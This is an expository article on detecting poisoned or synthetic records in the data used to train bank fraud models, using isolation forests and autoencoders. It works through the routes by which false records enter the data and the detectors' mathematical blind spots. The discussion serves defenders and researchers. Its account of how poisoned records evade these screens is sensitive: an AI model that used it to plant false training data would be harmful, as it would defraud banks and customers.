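# Isolation forests and autoencoders for detecting poisoned or synthetic records in financial transaction data, and their known blind spots

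## How false records enter the data that trains a fraud model

A fraud model is a program that learns from a bank's past transactions and then labels new ones legitimate or fraudulent. Banks depend on these models because their staff cannot inspect every payment, and they retrain them periodically because customers' habits and thieves' methods change. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) puts worldwide losses from payment fraud at $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020.

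When a bank retrains its fraud model, the payments it filed as normal last month become part of what the model treats as normal this month, so the next model can learn a false pattern from a false record in the files. One proposed defence is a screen, which scores the training records before each retraining and removes or holds the suspicious ones. The usual detectors for this are the isolation forest and the autoencoder. An isolation forest is a set of random trees that scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record, rebuilds it, and scores it by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. Whether either detector can catch false records depends a good deal on how those records got in.

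### One transfer, from payment to training data

If Giulia, a customer of an Italian bank, pays a plumber €180 by online transfer on a Tuesday evening, the bank writes one transaction record. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes online-banking data in which such a record has eight raw fields: the amount, the customer's identifier, the date and time, the IP address of the customer's device, the recipient's account number, that account's country, the network and country the connection came from, and the banking session's identifier.

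Besides these fields, the fraud model uses aggregated features that the bank computes from Giulia's history, because €180 means little without knowing what she usually spends. Suppose her transfers over the past month averaged €90, with a standard deviation of €40. The new payment is then (180 − 90) / 40 = 2.25 standard deviations above her average. Other features might count her transfers in the past day or record whether she has paid this account before. The model uses all of these to produce a suspicion score between 0 and 1, which the bank compares with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and Giulia's payment to her plumber scores 0.2, the bank sends the money.

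The record then needs a label. If the score had been high, an investigator would have reviewed the payment and decided whether it was fraud, often some time later. Lunghi and colleagues call this delay one of the peculiarities of the field. When the score is low, usually nobody reviews the payment, because bank staff generally check only the transactions that the system flags, as Paladini and colleagues point out. The transfer therefore enters the database as "legitimate" more or less by default, and the next retraining uses it as another example of a legitimate payment.

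Suppose a thief with Giulia's password made the same transfer, but to an account the thief controls. If the score is still 0.2, every later step is the same. The database then labels the fraud "legitimate", and the next model is trained on that record.

### Poisoning, evasion and how they join

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes poisoning from evasion. An attacker poisons a model by inserting or modifying training records to change what it learns. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker shapes a new input so that the model misjudges it.

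In banking, one payment can both evade a fraud model and poison it, because the bank trains on its own past decisions. In image recognition, these are usually separate attacks. A thief's transfer evades the current model when the bank accepts it, then poisons the next one when the bank retrains a few weeks later. Paladini and colleagues base their account of the threat on this loop, in which each accepted fraud moves the model's boundary a little in the thief's favour and makes room for a larger fraud. They assume that only an alert from the model ends the fraud, but a customer might read her statement and complain, and the bank could then correct the label. The threat depends heavily on how often that happens before the next retraining.

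The case also doesn't fit the standard terms neatly. In label flipping, the attacker supplies wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker controls the records but not their labels. Giulia's thief doesn't control the labels either, but the record still ends up with a wrong one because the bank mislabels it.

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that even many fraudsters working in parallel could inject enough transactions to affect training, because a production system handles so many each day. Poisoning research gives their doubt some support. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cites a review of 16 poisoning papers, mostly on images, in which 13 assumed that the attacker alters 10–30% of the training data. For a bank that trains on a million transfers, even 10% means 100,000 false payments.

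But Lunghi and colleagues also partly answer the volume objection. Retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate influence, so a thief may need far fewer records than the size of the archive suggests. The thief's aim is also narrower than in much of the poisoning literature. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability poisoning, which degrades a model for everyone and usually shows up in its ordinary performance figures, from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers on a few chosen cases and which they call notoriously hard to defend against. A thief only needs the model to miss fraud on the accounts the thief holds, and the bank would notice and replace a model that failed everywhere. Paladini and colleagues' experiment on Italian bank transfers concerns this targeted case. The volume objection therefore seems right about attempts to degrade a whole model, but it is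 much weaker against targeted poisoning.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, notes that slowly adding false records to the data used to retrain credit and fraud models can shift the models' thresholds while their overall accuracy appears stable. For example, if 50 records in 500,000 are false and the model gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points.

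### Routes in, and what the attacker controls on each

**Payments through compromised accounts.** Giulia's thief used this route. The thief gets in by phishing, by malware on the customer's device or by talking the customer into giving up credentials, then logs in as the customer or redirects a payment the customer has begun. The thief chooses the amount, timing and number of payments, but must send the money to an account from which they can collect it. They can't control the aggregated features, because the bank computes those from a mostly genuine history, and they can't control the labels either. Stolen accounts and cards also cost money, and the bank may block one at any time.

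The more a thief knows about a customer's past behaviour, the better the thief can imitate that customer. Malware that watches an online-banking session reveals much more about this behaviour than a stolen card number does. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a study of attacks on card-fraud detection, criticises the main earlier works for assuming access to the customer's transaction history. Results from bank transfers may therefore not carry over to cards.

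**Tampering with stored data or labels.** Someone who can write to the training database can falsify records without making any payments. An employee could relabel fifty known frauds as legitimate in a minute, or invent rows with any field, label or stored feature that their access rights permit. Access control and logging limit this attacker far more than the statistics of payments do. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), which draws on 42 interviews with financial firms and their suppliers, warns that data poisoning can occur at any stage of development and supply. Insiders were a particular worry in those interviews, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Treasury Urges Financial Sector to Address AI Cybersecurity Threats*.

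Outsiders seem to have little direct access to training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models* surveyed 271 AI practitioners, of whom 71.6% said third parties could not reach theirs and 6.6% said theirs was public. The figures don't measure insiders' access, though, and only 4.8% of the sample (about 13 people) worked in finance and insurance.

**Bought or shared datasets.** A database closed to outsiders can still contain records that came from outside. Among the practitioners in that survey whose training data was inaccessible to outsiders, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but about 17% drew more than half of their data from them. Public sources are only a rough proxy for the data banks buy, but the exposure is similar. According to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, "any machine learning model that sources third party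 data for training is vulnerable". An attacker who corrupts a dataset at its source can write complete records, including their labels, and can also write aggregated features if the supplier provides them precomputed. However, the attacker cannot change the bank's own records, and may not know which banks will use the data or how much weight they will give it.

The U.S. Treasury expects banks to rely more on outside data, and expects the integrity and origin of that data to become significant concerns. It also says firms share too little fraud data, because small banks see too few frauds to train good models alone. A common pool of fraud records would help small banks most, but it would also let one bad contributor put false records into the training data of many models.

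### Whether it has happened

Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam classifier. On VirusTotal, a service that gathers reports on malicious software, someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify it. None of these systems belonged to a bank, but all three kept updating on outside data, as a fraud model does.

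There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of poisoning in a bank fraud model. This is limited evidence of safety, because a poisoned record that came in through a stolen account looks, in the bank's own files, like any other fraud the model missed, and a bank that did find a pattern would have little reason to announce it. Surveys from other industries suggest that poisoning is rare and hard to recognise. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), two participants (1.4%) reported poisoning. Another described a similar problem, in which too many samples of one malware family made a new model worse than its predecessor, but blamed a badly configured filter.

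We therefore know about poisoned fraud models only from experiments, and there are few of them. Paladini and colleagues believed their 2023 work was the first on poisoning in fraud detection. Two years later, *FRAUD-RLA* counted only "a handful of works" on attacks of any kind against card-fraud systems.

### Synthetic does not mean poisoned

A synthetic record is one that a program or generative model produced in place of a real payment. Many are harmless, and banks and researchers make them on purpose. Banks can rarely release customer data, and Lunghi and colleagues point to generators of artificial transactions as a way around this, which also lets researchers control the conditions of the test. Synthetic records can also supplement real frauds, which make up such a tiny share of payments that a model has few examples to learn from. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi developed two methods that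 generate additional frauds, and they performed about as well as the best existing techniques for rebalancing data. Paladini and colleagues use artificial frauds as a defence. They alter genuine transfers to resemble those of a careful thief, label them correctly as fraud, and add them to the training data.

The same kinds of generator, including the adversarially trained networks known as GANs, could also produce falsely labeled records that serve an attacker. Whether a record is harmful depends on its label and what the model learns from it, not on how it was made. The transfer that Giulia's thief made is poison but not synthetic, since real money moved between real accounts. A perfect test for machine-made records would therefore reject a bank's own artificial frauds and accept the thief's transfer.

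### What a screen has to do

A supervised detector learns from labeled examples. This approach seldom works for finding poisoned records, because hardly anyone has a collection of known ones and the stored labels may themselves be wrong. An unsupervised detector instead learns how the records relate to one another, without using labels. It gives each record an anomaly score, which is an estimate of how unusual the record is. The bank sets a threshold, and the detector flags every record that scores above it.

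Suppose a training set of 100,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, and the screen flags 1,000 records, 80 of them poisoned. Recall, the share of poisoned records that the screen flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged records that are poisoned, is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The other 920 flagged records are false alarms, ordinary payments flagged by mistake. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned records but also produces more false alarms. Accuracy is useless here because a screen that flagged nothing would still be 99.9% accurate.

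All of this assumes that poisoned records tend to score high, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Most methods for cleaning training data assume that poisoned records are unusual and that a detector can filter them out. One such method, which Paudice and colleagues proposed in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), measures how far each record lies from a small set of trusted ones. Paladini and colleagues hold that in bank fraud, competent poison looks ordinary and a detector cannot filter it out, because the thief's transfers are "inliers crafted to mimic the original behavior of the victim". Vassilev and colleagues' findings, from work on other kinds of data, fall between these views. They report that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the training set, and worse against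 stealthy attacks.

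## Isolation forests: what they catch and what they miss

The isolation forest, introduced in 2008, uses only random cuts to separate records from one another. Most earlier detectors measured how far each record lay from its neighbours, or built a profile of normal data and looked for records that didn't fit. *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, a 2012 journal article by the method's inventors, starts from the premise that anomalies are "few and different". Such a record should end up alone after very few cuts, whereas an ordinary payment, with hundreds of similar payments around it, takes many.

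Isolation forests suit a bank that wants to screen its training data. The method ignores labels, so a fraudulent transfer mislabelled "legitimate" doesn't affect its results. It has few settings, and most users keep the original values of 100 trees built from 256 records each. It doesn't use distances between records, so nobody has to decide how to weigh a difference in euros against a difference in hours. It also takes little computation, because each tree needs only its small sample and scoring time grows in proportion to the number of records. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) reports that an isolation forest took 1.3 seconds on a public set of 284,807 card payments. Measuring the distance between every pair of those payments would take about 40 billion calculations.

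Isolation forests also compare well on accuracy. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Szalai and Horváth, who were proposing a rival detector, found that the isolation forest had the highest mean AUROC (0.756) of all the methods they compared on the smaller datasets of ADBench, a standard test collection. On the card payments it reached 0.950. *Detecting Insurance Fraud with Isolation Forests* (2021) analysed more than 10,000 German motor claims and found the method helpful even after controlling for the existing fraud checks. However, all of these tests measured how well the method detects fraud or other known anomalies, not records planted to mislead a model.

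### How the forest scores a record

To build one tree, the algorithm draws 256 records at random from the training data. It randomly picks a field, such as the amount, and a split value between the smallest and largest amounts in the sample. If the amounts run from €2 to €4,000 and the split value is €1,310, every record up to €1,310 goes left and the rest go right. The algorithm then splits each side the same way, using a new random field and a new value from the range of that side's records. It stops when every record is alone or when the tree reaches a depth limit, which is normally 8 splits for 256 records (the base-2 logarithm of 256).

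A record's path length, h, is the number of splits between the top of the tree and the record's final position. If the depth limit leaves several records together, the algorithm adds an estimate of the further splits needed to separate them. It builds the other 99 trees from fresh samples, runs every record in the archive through all 100, and averages each record's path lengths to get E[h].

Path lengths grow with the size of the sample, so the algorithm divides the average by a typical path length for a sample of n records:

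c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

H(n−1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1), which is close to ln(n−1) + 0.577. The formula comes from computer science, where it gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a structure with the same shape as an isolation tree. The anomaly score is then

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.118, so c is 12.237 − 1.992, or about 10.24. A record with an average path of 5 splits scores 2^(−5/10.24) = 0.71. One with an average path of 10.24 scores exactly 0.5, and one with an average path of 15 scores 0.36. The score only rescales the average depth to between 0 and 1, so ranking records from highest to lowest score is the same as ranking them from shallowest to deepest.

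### Depth in a single field

For a long time, the case for isolation forests rested mostly on experiments. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, derived an expression for the limit of a forest's scores as the number of trees grows. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, gave an exact formula for data with one field, simple enough to work by hand.

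One way to analyze an isolation forest is to follow a single record down a tree. At each step the record belongs to a group of values, described by its smallest and largest members. A random split removes some of the values on one side of the record, and the group shrinks until only the record remains. The probability that the split lands in a particular gap between neighboring values is the width of that gap divided by the width of the whole group. Because the next step depends only on the current group, the process is a random walk, and its expected number of steps is the record's expected depth.

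For values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, their Theorem 3.5 gives the expected depth of record i as

h(xᵢ) = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁), for j from 2 to i, plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ), for j from i+1 to n.

Each fraction is the gap between two neighbouring values, divided by the distance from record i to the far end of that gap. To see why, we count each split on the record's path once, crediting it to the nearest value it removes. A split is credited to a value on the left of record i only if it lands in the gap immediately to that value's right. The split that removes the value is equally likely to land anywhere between the value and record i, so the probability is the gap divided by the distance between the two. Adding these probabilities over all the other values gives the expected number of splits. Szalai and Horváth later reached the same formula by a shorter proof.

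Take six payments of €10, €12, €14, €16, €18 and €100. The depth of the €100 payment is

2/90 + 2/88 + 2/86 + 2/84 + 82/82 = 1.09.

The first split isolates the €100 payment with probability 82/90, or 91%. The €10 payment has an average depth of 2.99 and the €18 payment 3.08, while the three in between range from 3.77 to 3.95. For six records, the normalizing constant c is 2.9, so the €100 payment scores 0.77 and the €10 payment 0.49, which is the kind of separation the method was designed to produce.

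The example also shows that an ordinary record at the edge is shallower than one in the middle, because random splits can cut off an edge record from one side, while a middle record needs at least one cut on each side. This difference is unrelated to how odd a record is, and it explains much of what the forest misses.

### Lone records in the middle

Zheng and colleagues used the formula to calculate how far an anomaly must stand apart to become the shallowest record in the data. They compared the forest with a k-nearest-neighbours detector, which scores each record by its average distance to its k closest records. In their results, U and L are the widest and narrowest gaps between neighbouring ordinary values, κ is the ratio U/L, n₀ is the number of ordinary records, and n₁ is the number of anomalies in a group.

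| Position of the anomaly | Gap needed, isolation forest | Gap needed, k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at the edge | more than U·κ | more than U + (k−1)(U−L)/2 |
| Alone in the middle | grows as √(n₀κ) | grows as k(U−L) |
| In a group at the edge | grows as n₁²κ | grows as k(U−L) |

Suppose neighbouring ordinary amounts are between €1 and €20 apart. Then κ is 20, and a lone payment at the top must be more than €400 above the next one to guarantee that the forest ranks it first. With a gap between €20 and €400, the result depends on how the other amounts are spaced. K-nearest neighbours with k = 5 would need a gap of only €58. The forest therefore needs a larger gap, but its thresholds depend only on the data, while those of k-nearest neighbours depend on k, which someone has to choose without knowing what the anomalies look like.

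The threshold for a lone record in the middle matters because customers often make payments of several typical sizes. A small firm might pay suppliers less than €500 at a time and make monthly payroll transfers of around €40,000. A single transfer of €15,000 would be unusual for the firm, even though it falls between these amounts.

A small example shows the effect. With payments of €10, €12, €14, €20, €26, €28 and €30, the €20 payment is three times as far from its nearest neighbour as any other. Its depth is

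(2/10 + 2/8 + 6/6) + (6/6 + 2/8 + 2/10) = 2.90.

The ordinary €10 payment and the €30 payment both have a depth of 2.69, so the forest ranks them as more anomalous than the isolated middle payment. If the gaps on either side of the middle payment widen from €6 to €8, its depth falls to 2.73 and that of the €10 payment rises to 2.74, so the middle payment only just becomes the shallowest. A nearest-neighbour detector with k set to 1 or 2 would easily catch the middle payment in either case.

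Zheng and colleagues' standard of success is strict, since a bank would flag more than one record. Flagging the three shallowest payments in the example would catch the €20 payment but also raise two false alarms. Detecting a middle record also gets harder with more data, because the distance it needs, measured in ordinary gaps, grows with the square root of the number of ordinary records. That distance is about ten times as large for 10,000 records as for 100.

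The formula requires that no two values are equal and that each tree uses all the data, with no depth limit. The thresholds also assume that κ is at least √(n+3). Zheng and colleagues checked the 933,440 fields in the OpenML benchmark datasets and found that almost all had no repeated values and satisfied the condition on κ. In payment data, however, prices such as €9.99 and round sums such as €50 often recur. The formula gives exact depths for the evenly spaced amounts in the worked examples, but the thresholds in the table don't strictly apply to them because their κ is close to 1.

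### Groups that hide their own members

An attacker who wants to change what a fraud model learns has a reason to repeat similar records, because one record seldom has much effect. Repetition also makes the records less "few" in the sense of "few and different", an effect usually called masking. If three payments of €98, €100 and €102 replace the single €100 payment in the first example, the depth of the €100 payment rises from 1.09 to 3.07, slightly more than the 3.04 of the ordinary €10 payment. This happens because the other two payments now lie between it and the empty space on either side.

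The forest misses only the €100 payment, however. The €98 and €102 payments, with depths of 2.59 and 2.54, are still the shallowest of the eight, so an analyst who looked at them would probably notice the €100 payment too. The example is also extreme, because three of its eight records are anomalies. With ten ordinary payments, from €10 to €28 in steps of €2, the forest finds all three anomalies, because the €100 payment has a depth of 3.19 and the shallowest ordinary payment has a depth of 3.67.

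The group's share of the data therefore matters most, and beyond a certain share, extra distance doesn't make the group easier to detect. Suppose a tree contains 256 amounts, evenly spaced except for one group very far from the rest. By Theorem 3.5, the middle of the group becomes deeper than the shallowest ordinary records once the group has 23 members, about 9% of the sample. With 26 members, about 10%, 12 are deeper than the shallowest ordinary records, however far away the group lies. So masking begins to matter at about the low end of the 10–30% share that most poisoning papers assume.

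Real attacks on a bank would probably involve a far smaller share, and here the forest's small samples help. If 100 of 100,000 records are poisoned, a sample of 256 contains none of them 77% of the time, and two or more only about 3% of the time. Poisoned records therefore rarely appear together in a tree, where they could mask each other. Szalai and Horváth saw the same effect in their detector, which replaces random splits with distances between records. On a medical dataset with many nearly identical anomalies, the detector's AUROC was 0.836 when it used all the data, 0.859 with samples of 256, and 0.914 with samples of only 4. On other datasets, samples that small made it worse.

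Small samples also have a drawback. A tree whose sample contains no poisoned records can score one only against the ordinary records it was built from. Zheng and colleagues proved that, in one field, a value beyond the edge of the sample gets the same depth as the most extreme value inside it, so the depth can show that a value lies at or beyond the edge, but not how far beyond. A tree built from the payments of €10 to €18 gives a depth of 2.08 to the €18 payment and to payments of €19, €100 and €1 million.

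Pelletier proved that, in the limit of very large datasets, the isolation forest misses dense groups of anomalies but tolerates sparse anomalies in its training data. It still handles groups better than some alternatives. When Szalai and Horváth generated a dataset whose anomalies formed a single tight cluster, the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.956, while k-nearest neighbours had 0.002. K-nearest neighbours ranked nearly every anomaly as less anomalous than nearly every normal record, because each anomaly had close neighbours in its own cluster.

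### Several fields at once

The exact formula doesn't extend to transaction records, which have many fields. In one field, a record's depth is the sum of a part from its left and a part from its right. Zheng and colleagues show that this already fails for four points in two fields, (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). Calculating the depth in each field and taking the average also fails. For the point (1, 1), the average is 492/288, while the true depth is 491/288.

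The error is tiny, but it rules out any simple general formula. Even five points in two fields can be arranged in at least six ways that each need a different formula. A split on one field also changes which records remain together, and therefore the ranges of all the other fields, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of fields. Nobody has proved comparable thresholds for real transaction records, so the one-field results are best read as a guide to how the forest tends to behave.

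Some blind spots appear only when records have several fields. Each split uses one field, so the forest can divide the data only with horizontal and vertical lines. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* that this hides anomalies that line up with normal clusters along the axes. For example, a company might make large payroll transfers at the end of each month and small supplier payments in the middle. A large transfer in the middle of the month would then have a common amount and a common date, but the combination would be unusual. The forest can still isolate this record, but it needs several well-placed splits, so the record gets a longer path and looks more normal than it is.

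A bank can partly get round this by supplying the combination as a field of its own. The aggregated feature that compares Giulia's payment with her usual spending is one example, and a single split can cut it. The remedy works only for combinations that someone thought of in advance. (An autoencoder, by contrast, learns relations between fields from the data.)

Adding fields can also make a poisoned record harder to detect, because the forest chooses the field for each split at random, regardless of which fields are useful. Suppose a record is unusual only in its amount. With 8 fields and at most 8 splits on a path, the chance that a path includes a split on the amount is at most 66%. With 50 fields it is at most 15%, so in most trees the amount doesn't affect where the record ends up.

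Researchers disagree on how much irrelevant fields weaken isolation forests. Cao and colleagues list robustness to such fields among the strengths of isolation methods. But Kang and Kim (2025), in *Robust Isolation Forest Using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method*, added 10 to 100 fields of random noise to six datasets and found that the ordinary forest's accuracy fell significantly. The arithmetic and the experiment both suggest that the forest is not robust to large numbers of useless fields, so a bank that gives it every column in the database is likely to weaken its screen.

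Categorical fields cause a different problem. A forest can split only on numbers, so the bank has to turn a field such as transaction type into a numeric code. Suppose it uses 1 for a card payment, 2 for a transfer and 3 for a cash withdrawal. A split at 2.5 then groups card payments with transfers, even though the order of the codes is arbitrary.

The numbering also affects the scores. If the sample contains all five types but only one record of a rare type, then by Theorem 3.5 it takes an expected 2.08 splits on this field to isolate that record when the rare type has code 1 or 5, and 3.00 when it has code 3. The bank could make the same record look more or less anomalous by renumbering its list. The common alternative is a separate yes-or-no field for every category, which removes the false order but can add hundreds of fields, most of them irrelevant to any given record. Recipients' account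 numbers and device addresses cause the same problem on a larger scale.

### Attempts to repair the forest

Most variants of the isolation forest aim at one of these weaknesses. SCiForest (2010) targets clustered anomalies. It generates several candidate cuts, each based on a random combination of fields, and keeps the one that best divides the records into two compact groups, which should separate a tight cluster early. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) addressed the bias of splitting one field at a time. Its cuts run through the data at random angles, which reduces the false patterns that horizontal and vertical cuts leave in the scores. Deep isolation forest (2023) goes further by passing the records through neural networks with random, untrained weights before the trees split them, so that a straight cut in the transformed data corresponds to a curved one in the original.

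Kang and Kim's method, the robust isolation forest, tries to address both irrelevant fields and badly placed cuts. For each split, it considers the original fields and five random combinations of them. It discards candidates whose values are spread evenly, since these offer no natural place to cut, and chooses one of the rest at random. It then places the cut in a sparse region, using a technique from image processing that finds the valley between two peaks in a histogram, or the foot of a single peak. A cut that separates a small minority from a large majority also adds less than one full step to the path, which makes the minority records look even shallower.

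Kang and Kim compared these variants on 24 datasets, including the public set of 284,807 card payments. They used a later version of the extended forest, the generalised forest, which avoids the empty branches the extended forest can produce.

| Method | Blind spot it addresses | Mean AUROC, 24 datasets | AUROC, card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | – | 0.8083 | 0.9501 |
| SCiForest | clustered anomalies | 0.8032 | 0.9278 |
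| Generalised forest | one field per split | 0.7976 | 0.9519 |
| Deep forest | one field per split, straight cuts | 0.7748 | 0.9499 |
| Robust forest | irrelevant fields, poorly placed cuts | 0.8315 | 0.9496 |

The older variants did worse than the ordinary forest on average, though each did better on some datasets. The robust forest had the best average and still performed well when Kang and Kim added the noise fields. But its advantage over the ordinary forest was not statistically significant, and it had no advantage on card payments. Kang and Kim also chose some of its settings by experimenting on these datasets, which tends to inflate a method's results. Most of the gain came from where it places the cuts. Its average fell only to 0.8302 without the random combinations of fields, but to 0.8237 with random cut positions.

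This suggests that splitting one field at a time hurts detection less in practice than you would expect from the geometry, at least on the standard datasets. Szalai and Horváth's results support this. Their detector leaves no horizontal or vertical patterns in its scores, and an ensemble version of it had a mean AUROC of 0.7634 across all of ADBench, against 0.7632 for the isolation forest. The ensemble's results did vary far less from one random run to the next. None of these benchmarks contains anomalies designed to exploit the bias, so we can't tell from them how much it would matter against an attacker who knew about it.

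*SilIF* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) examines what the forest loses by averaging path lengths when it is used to detect transaction fraud. Two payments can have the same average depth even though one is fairly shallow in every tree and the other is very shallow in some trees and very deep in the rest. SilIF keeps all 100 path lengths for each payment and uses them to sort the payments into eight groups. It then measures how well each payment fits its own group compared with the nearest other group, and adds this measure to the ordinary score. A payment that is hard to isolate on average can still receive a high score if its pattern across the trees is unusual, which might help detect anomalies in the middle of the data.

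Gopalakrishnan tested SilIF on two datasets. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds and, for random guessing, equals the share of frauds in the data. On IEEE-CIS, which has about 590,000 real online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, the ordinary forest scored 0.126 and SilIF scored 0.134. SilIF beat the ordinary forest in all five runs, but a much simpler method, which groups the payments themselves and scores each one by its distance from the centre of its group, averaged 0.145. On Sparkov, which has 1.85 million simulated card payments, SilIF scored 0.009, compared with 0.014 for the ordinary forest.

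Sparkov was also the dataset on which the ordinary forest did worst relative to a simpler detector. That detector, which builds a histogram for each field and adds up how rare each value is, scored about 0.35 on a sample of 100,000 payments. Four of the forest's six fields were the coordinates of customers and merchants. If location is a weak predictor of fraud in this simulation, most of the forest's splits were wasted, although Gopalakrishnan didn't test that explanation.

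SilIF is also weak against poisoned records that are near-copies of one another, because they take almost the same path through every tree and so have almost identical fingerprints. If there are enough of them to form one of the eight groups, each will fit its group very well and SilIF will rate it as less suspicious. Gopalakrishnan advises users to try several weights for the new measure on validation data before choosing one. A bank can do that for fraud, because it has past cases, but it would struggle to do so for poisoned records.

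## Autoencoders: what they catch and what they miss

An autoencoder learns from the data how the fields of ordinary records go together. Unlike an isolation forest, it can therefore flag a payment whose values are each ordinary but don't normally occur together, even if nobody has added the combination as a separate field.

Suppose Giulia makes about two transfers a week, usually of similar size, averaging €90 per transfer and €180 per week. Dividing each value by its average puts both fields on the same scale, so most of her records contain two nearly equal numbers, such as 0.5 and 0.5 in a week of small transfers or 2 and 2 in a week of large ones. Then a record shows a €45 transfer and a €450 weekly total, or 0.5 and 2.5 after scaling. She has often made €45 transfers and has had €450 weeks, but together these values imply about ten small transfers in one week, and she never makes that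 many.

### How an autoencoder scores a record

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the record into a shorter list of numbers called the middle layer, and a decoder, which rebuilds the record, exactly or approximately, from that list. The smallest autoencoder that could handle Giulia's records has two inputs, one number in the middle and two outputs. Its encoder averages the two inputs, and its decoder copies the average to both outputs. It turns (2, 2) into 2 and back into (2, 2) with no error. It turns (0.5, 2.5) into 1.5 and then into (1.5, 1.5), so both fields are wrong by 1.

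The usual anomaly score is the mean squared error. For a record with fields x₁ to xₙ and rebuilt values y₁ to yₙ, it is

error = [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n

The expensive week scores 0 and the week of ten small transfers scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Real records never fit a pattern exactly, so every record has some error. The bank sets a threshold that flags about as many records as its staff can check. The separate terms in the sum show which fields the network rebuilt badly, which helps an investigator see why the record was flagged.

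The detection depends on the narrow middle layer. If that layer held two numbers, the network could pass both fields straight through and rebuild any record. Because it holds only one, the network has to keep whatever is most useful for rebuilding Giulia's normal records, which is their overall size, and it loses the difference between the two fields. That difference is close to 0 in her normal records and 2 in the odd one.

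Training an autoencoder starts with random weights. Each step measures the average error in rebuilding a batch of records and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and this repeats thousands of times. If 99,900 of 100,000 records are ordinary, nearly all of the average error comes from them, so training mostly improves how well the autoencoder rebuilds ordinary records. Autoencoder screening assumes that the rebuilding of unusual records will improve less.

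*Autoencoders and anomaly detection*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, shows this on simulated card payments with 15 fields. Training reduced the network's average reconstruction error from 0.93 to 0.00008, although the network never used the fraud labels. After training, the average error was 0.0018 for frauds and 0.00007 for genuine payments, or about 27 times higher for frauds.

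That network had 20 numbers in its middle layer, more than the 15 fields it had to rebuild, so it didn't have to compress them. It still separated many frauds, apparently because it had learned to copy common records more exactly than rare ones. When the Fraud Detection Handbook cut the middle layer to two numbers, the average error was still about 0.35 after 180 passes through the data. A bank therefore needs a middle layer wide enough to rebuild ordinary payments accurately, but a layer that is too wide may also rebuild anomalies too well.

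### Turning a payment into numbers

How the bank encodes the fields matters much more for an autoencoder than for an isolation forest. Switching a field from euros to cents doesn't change a forest's splits. But an autoencoder's squared error adds the fields together, so an error of €50 would add 2,500 to the sum and an error of 5 hours only 25. The standard remedy is to subtract each field's average and divide by its standard deviation.

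Amounts need more than that, because a few enormous payments can dominate both the standard deviation and the training. In *Enhancing Financial Crime Identification in Traditional Banking through Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, a master's thesis on accounts at an Italian bank, Marinacci (2025) first replaced amounts with ln(1 + x), keeping the sign of negative ones. This turns €100 into 4.6 and €1 million into 13.8. It also changes which errors count as large, since a step from €10,000 to €20,000 becomes about the same size as one from €100 to €200.

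Recording the time of day as an hour from 0 to 23 puts 11 p.m. and midnight at opposite ends of the scale. The Fraud Detection Handbook avoids this problem with two yes-or-no fields, one for nights and one for weekends. Karnavou, Cascavilla and colleagues (2025), in *I know you're a fraud*, kept the hour but added a field for whether it fell within the cardholder's usual hours and another for the time since the previous payment. A purchase at 3 a.m. is routine for some customers and strange for others, and the network can learn this only if a field describes the customer's habits.

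Categories are usually encoded as one yes-or-no column each, as with forests. If the network confidently rebuilds a transfer as a cash withdrawal, it gets two columns wrong by 1 each, which adds 2 to the sum of squares. An amount that is wrong by 1.4 standard deviations also adds about 2. The two mistakes count equally because of the encoding, not because anyone judged them equally suspicious.

A bank can change which records the screen flags by giving some fields more weight. Suppose the network gets payment A's amount wrong by 2 standard deviations and payment B's category wrong, and rebuilds everything else perfectly. A's squared errors sum to 4 and B's to 2, so A ranks higher. If the bank triples the weight of categories, B's sum rises to 6 and B ranks higher.

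Marinacci used squared error for 92 numerical fields and, for the 4 yes-or-no fields and 2 categorical ones, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. The training objective averaged the error within each type of field and then added the three averages. With equal weights, a given error in one yes-or-no field therefore counted 23 times as much (92 / 4) as the same error in one numerical field. Of the weights Marinacci tried for the yes-or-no fields, the best were 1 for private individuals and 0.5 for companies and other organisations. Choosing these weights required a list of accounts already known to be suspicious, and a bank has no such list of poisoned records.

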